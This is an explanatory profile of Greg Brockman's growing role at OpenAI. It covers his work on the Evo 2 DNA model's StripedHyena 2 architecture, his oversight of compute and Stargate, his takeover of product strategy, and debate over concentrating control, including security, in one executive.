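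Evo 2 can also process 1 million nucleotides at once (its context), eight times as many as Evo 1. Biologists want a long context because distant parts of a genome can affect each other. But most language models rely on attention, which compares every position in a sequence with every other. A million nucleotides make about a trillion pairs, or half that if the model compares each position only with earlier ones. The number of pairs grows with the square of the length, so with attention alone the eightfold increase would have required 64 times as many comparisons.

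The researchers' solution was a new architecture, StripedHyena 2, which Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, describe in detail. It replaces most of the attention with convolutions. A convolution slides a filter, a list of learned weights, along the sequence and adds up the weighted values beneath it. If the filter has seven weights, the output at position t is

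yₜ = h₀xₜ + h₁xₜ₋₁ + … + h₆xₜ₋₆

where x is the input and h the filter. This takes seven multiplications per position however long the sequence is, so doubling the length only doubles the work.

StripedHyena 2 combines filters of three lengths. Short filters of about seven weights pick up local patterns, medium ones of about 128 cover a wider neighbourhood, and the longest span the whole sequence. Calculating the longest filters directly would take about as many steps as attention, but a mathematical shortcut called the fast Fourier transform cuts this to tens of millions of steps for a million nucleotides. Each layer also multiplies several filtered versions of the input together, so its response depends on the content of the sequence.

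Attention is still better at retrieving one particular item from far back in a sequence, and Ku and colleagues kept five attention layers in every model. The computation in those five layers still grows with the square of the sequence length.

The mixture predicted DNA better than attention alone and ran faster. Ku and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models on 400 billion nucleotides each and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next letter. Random guessing among four letters would score 4, while the all-attention model scored 3.09 and the one with all three filters scored 2.83. At 40 billion parameters, StripedHyena 2 trained 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimised version of the standard attention-based design.

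The researchers first trained their 7-billion-parameter model on stretches of 8,192 nucleotides, then lengthened the stretches in steps. Perplexity fell from 2.78 at about 32,000 nucleotides to 2.60 at a million. This suggests that the model was using distant nucleotides, although some of the improvement may have come from the additional training.

Researchers have since used Evo 2 to design viruses that attack bacteria, Arc Institute reports in *Evo 2*, an article marking the model's publication in *Nature* in 2026. Of 285 designs tested, 16 worked. Evo 2 did better at this than Evo 1, probably because of its new architecture, according to the institute.

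### What Brockman contributed

Arc said in its announcement that the team had to rethink how a model could quickly take in so much data, and that Brockman "spent part of a sabbatical working to tackle this problem". The announcement does not credit him with designing StripedHyena 2.

The author lists leave it unclear how much he did. He is tenth of sixteen authors on the StripedHyena 2 paper, which lists Jerome Ku, Eric Nguyen and David Romero as equal contributors and Michael Poli as the corresponding author. On the *Nature* paper he is sixth of several dozen, largely because of his surname. The first five names are in alphabetical order, followed by a second alphabetical sequence of fifteen people from Brockman to Yang. He therefore seems to belong to a second group of contributors, behind the five who led the work.

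Much of the StripedHyena 2 paper is about running the calculations efficiently on many chips, which is close to what Brockman had done at OpenAI. A sequence of a million nucleotides is too long to process comfortably on one chip, so the researchers split it among many. With a seven-weight filter, each chip needs only the last six positions from its neighbour. Brockman plausibly worked on problems like this, but that is a guess based on his background.

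The StripedHyena 2 paper lists Brockman as an "independent researcher", with OpenAI as his current address, so he evidently did not do the work for OpenAI. He may have become involved through Patrick Collison, who had hired him at Stripe and is also an author of the Evo 2 paper.

A spokesperson told Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, that Brockman stayed in touch with OpenAI during the leave and followed its developments. A former colleague recalled that after earlier bursts of work he would "go off like a bear and hibernate for a few weeks". In 2024 he seems to have spent some of his time off on more engineering. His description of the leave as a vacation may still be accurate, since working on a problem one enjoys, with no staff to manage, can be restful.

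### Computing power

Within weeks of his November 2024 memo, which mentioned a new technical role, Brockman became head of a group called Scaling. He told Goldman that it "merged the deep learning engineering of both our research and applied teams". Its job was to secure the compute OpenAI needed and get the most out of it, for training new models and for running ChatGPT. This gave him a defined area of responsibility, which insiders had said he lacked before the leave.

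Brockman's job soon grew to include data centres as well as software. On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. By October, when Heath (2025) interviewed him, Brockman was overseeing it, and Peter Hoeschele, the head of its team, reported directly to him.

Brockman also negotiated with suppliers. That October, OpenAI agreed to install about six gigawatts' worth of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and the deal let OpenAI acquire up to 10% of AMD. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Goldman that such partnerships normally start small and grow in stages, but Brockman wanted the full scale from the start. She praised his "maniacal focus" on compute. Su was not a neutral judge, since she had just sold OpenAI tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips, but her account of the negotiations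 is specific and fits what others have said about Brockman's impatience.

By November 2025, OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, more than 100 times its reported annual revenue of about $13 billion. Brockman responded that revenue would follow compute. He thought ten times as much compute would bring in nearly ten times the revenue.

That may be true while customers are waiting for capacity, but it is much less certain over the life of a data centre. Suppliers were also investing in OpenAI while OpenAI bought their products, and Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, worried that such deals could artificially inflate valuations.

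The following June, Brockman still argued in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that if the leading laboratories' models kept improving at about the same pace, the one with the most compute would win. He estimated that only 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, so demand had much room to grow. His argument about compute would be weaker if one laboratory found a much more efficient method, because the size of its data centres would then matter less.

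This was a big change from 2023, when a Time profile reported that Brockman worked 60 to 100 hours a week and spent around 80% of that time coding. Even then, he said the real aim was to multiply the output of the whole company, since an engineer who does the work of ten people only doubles the output of a ten-person team.

His formal position was slower to change. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi that The Information updated in November 2025, still listed him among the key people who were not at the very top.

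### From computing to products

OpenAI closed its Sora video app in the spring of 2026. Brockman told Big Technology that the reason was his confidence in text models. In September he told Stratechery that Sora was "amazing technology", but that OpenAI was short of compute and could not put entertainment ahead of its other work. He admitted that cancelling products was painful.

At about the same time, according to the newsletter oswarld, Altman told staff in a memo that he would no longer oversee the safety and security teams directly. Safety went to Mark Chen's research organisation and security to Brockman's Scaling group, leaving Altman to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres. This is a second-hand summary of the memo, but it would explain why Brockman was answering questions about OpenAI's security in September.

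Brockman first ran OpenAI's products while filling in for Fidji Simo, the executive in charge of them, during her medical leave. On Friday 15 May, OpenAI told staff that he would officially lead product strategy as well as his infrastructure work, according to a WIRED report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said that Simo had worked with him on the changes and that it expected her back.

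The reorganisation created four divisions under Brockman, which Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts Greg Brockman in Charge of Product* lists as follows:

| Division | Leader |
|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux |
| Enterprise customers | Nick Turley |
| Consumer products | Ashley Alexander |
| Infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji |

OpenAI also began to combine ChatGPT, its coding assistant Codex and its service for outside developers into a single platform for agents. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wanted "to do one thing" rather than have separate consumer and enterprise businesses. He partly agreed with the criticism that OpenAI had been late to agents. He also said that people did not necessarily get the full benefit of more intelligent models from ordinary chat, especially if they used it to replace a search engine.

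Simo did not return to her post. On 10 July, Stanciuc (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*, reported that she was becoming a part-time adviser because her illness had worsened. Brockman had already been running products for months, although PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) presents her change of role as the moment he took over. From July, he was no longer filling in until she returned.

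### The August departures

Two more senior executives, Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser, left in August. Lightcap had recently moved from chief operating officer to special projects, and Dresser, the chief revenue officer, had taken on his operating duties. Some of those duties passed to Brockman when she left. In The Verge's podcast interview *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, the reporter Hayden Field described Brockman as in effect running OpenAI's daily operations, while Altman concentrated on long-term direction and the planned IPO.

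The Verge's *It’s Greg Brockman’s OpenAI now*, the article behind the interview, describes him as having "quietly amassed power". Field did not think he had planned it. In her account, people changed jobs and then left, and Brockman ended up with their responsibilities because he stayed. That explains Simo's case well, but Dresser's less so. According to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, published in November, Brockman called Dresser in August, eight months after she had started, to tell her that her time at OpenAI was ending. He may have been passing on a decision he had made with Altman, but by then he was helping to decide or carry out the changes as well as inheriting the work.

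Field also asked what Brockman was not in charge of. One such area was research, which Mark Chen led. Jackson Chen (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that one executive would oversee both research and safety. Brockman did not keep all of Dresser's work either. Forlini (2026) reported on 17 September, in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales*, that Dali Rajic had become chief revenue officer less than a month earlier and had already made a first major hire.

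### Focus and concentrated control

The best argument for giving one person so much responsibility is that OpenAI never has enough compute. Research and product teams compete for it, and product teams also compete with each other. If each product has its own powerful head, every head has reason to defend their share, and closing a product like Sora becomes very hard. Brockman knows both the data centres and the software, and Altman trusts him. He could also reassign engineers to security after the Hugging Face break-in, a decision that several rival executives might have argued about for weeks.

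Brockman has also cited continuity as an advantage. When CNBC asked him about the departures, he said OpenAI had gone through different sets of leaders but "I'm constant, Sam is a constant". Field thought this was mostly something he had to say. She expected the repeated reorganisations to unsettle employees and hurt productivity, at least for a while, and noted that Lightcap had been at OpenAI for years. Brockman's argument is also slightly odd for a company to make, because a company that depends on two people is in trouble if either leaves, and both had briefly left in November 2023.

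One person can follow only so much. Field pointed out that consumer, enterprise, health and personal finance products handle data in very different ways. A former engineer told Goldman that when OpenAI had about 200 employees, Brockman had set the messaging program Slack to notify him of every message in the company. He could not keep up that way now, since OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by late 2025. He has to rely on his four division heads, so the arrangement will work only if he lets them do their jobs.

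Former colleagues disagree about how likely that is. One told Goldman that Brockman was "the heartbeat of OpenAI", and another that he would "work around people if necessary" when things moved too slowly. The second description resembles complaints from before the leave, although OpenAI told Goldman that the most serious, Sutskever's allegation of bullying, was untrue. Brockman has clearer authority to work around people in his own divisions than he had when he was joining other executives' projects, but those people now have fewer places to take a complaint.

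Concentrated control is hardest to defend when it covers security. If oswarld's account of the memo is right and the arrangement still holds, the executive who benefits most from releasing a product also runs the team that might want to delay it. The Information reported in November that Brockman was pushing OpenAI towards cybersecurity and "a showdown over AI safety". The quoted phrase is from a headline and may exaggerate, but his Stratechery interview two months earlier shows what such a dispute could be about.

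He argued there for what OpenAI calls the "Defender's Window". Models that are good at finding security flaws will eventually reach attackers, so defenders should get them first and use the time to repair their systems. He criticised the instinct to restrict access very tightly, because defenders without access lose time. But wider access also gives attackers more chances to obtain the model early or to pose as defenders. Someone could reasonably agree with Brockman about the window and still want a person without a commercial interest to decide who gets access.

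Brockman has given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports President Trump, and millions to Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Altman has described the Trump donation as personal. Field expected Brockman's giving to help OpenAI in Washington and anger some of its employees, and thought the company would find it harder to distance itself from his politics now that he runs so much of it.

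Brockman once had similar worries about concentrated power. The Verge reported that in OpenAI's early years, he and Sutskever sometimes questioned why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive, and said they did not want AGI to lead to a dictatorship. A technology consultant with friends who had worked at OpenAI told Goldman that Brockman "does not go sideways with Sam on company strategy". That account is second-hand, and two people who have worked together for a decade may simply agree. But if it is accurate, Altman has put most of the company under someone who is now unlikely to challenge him.
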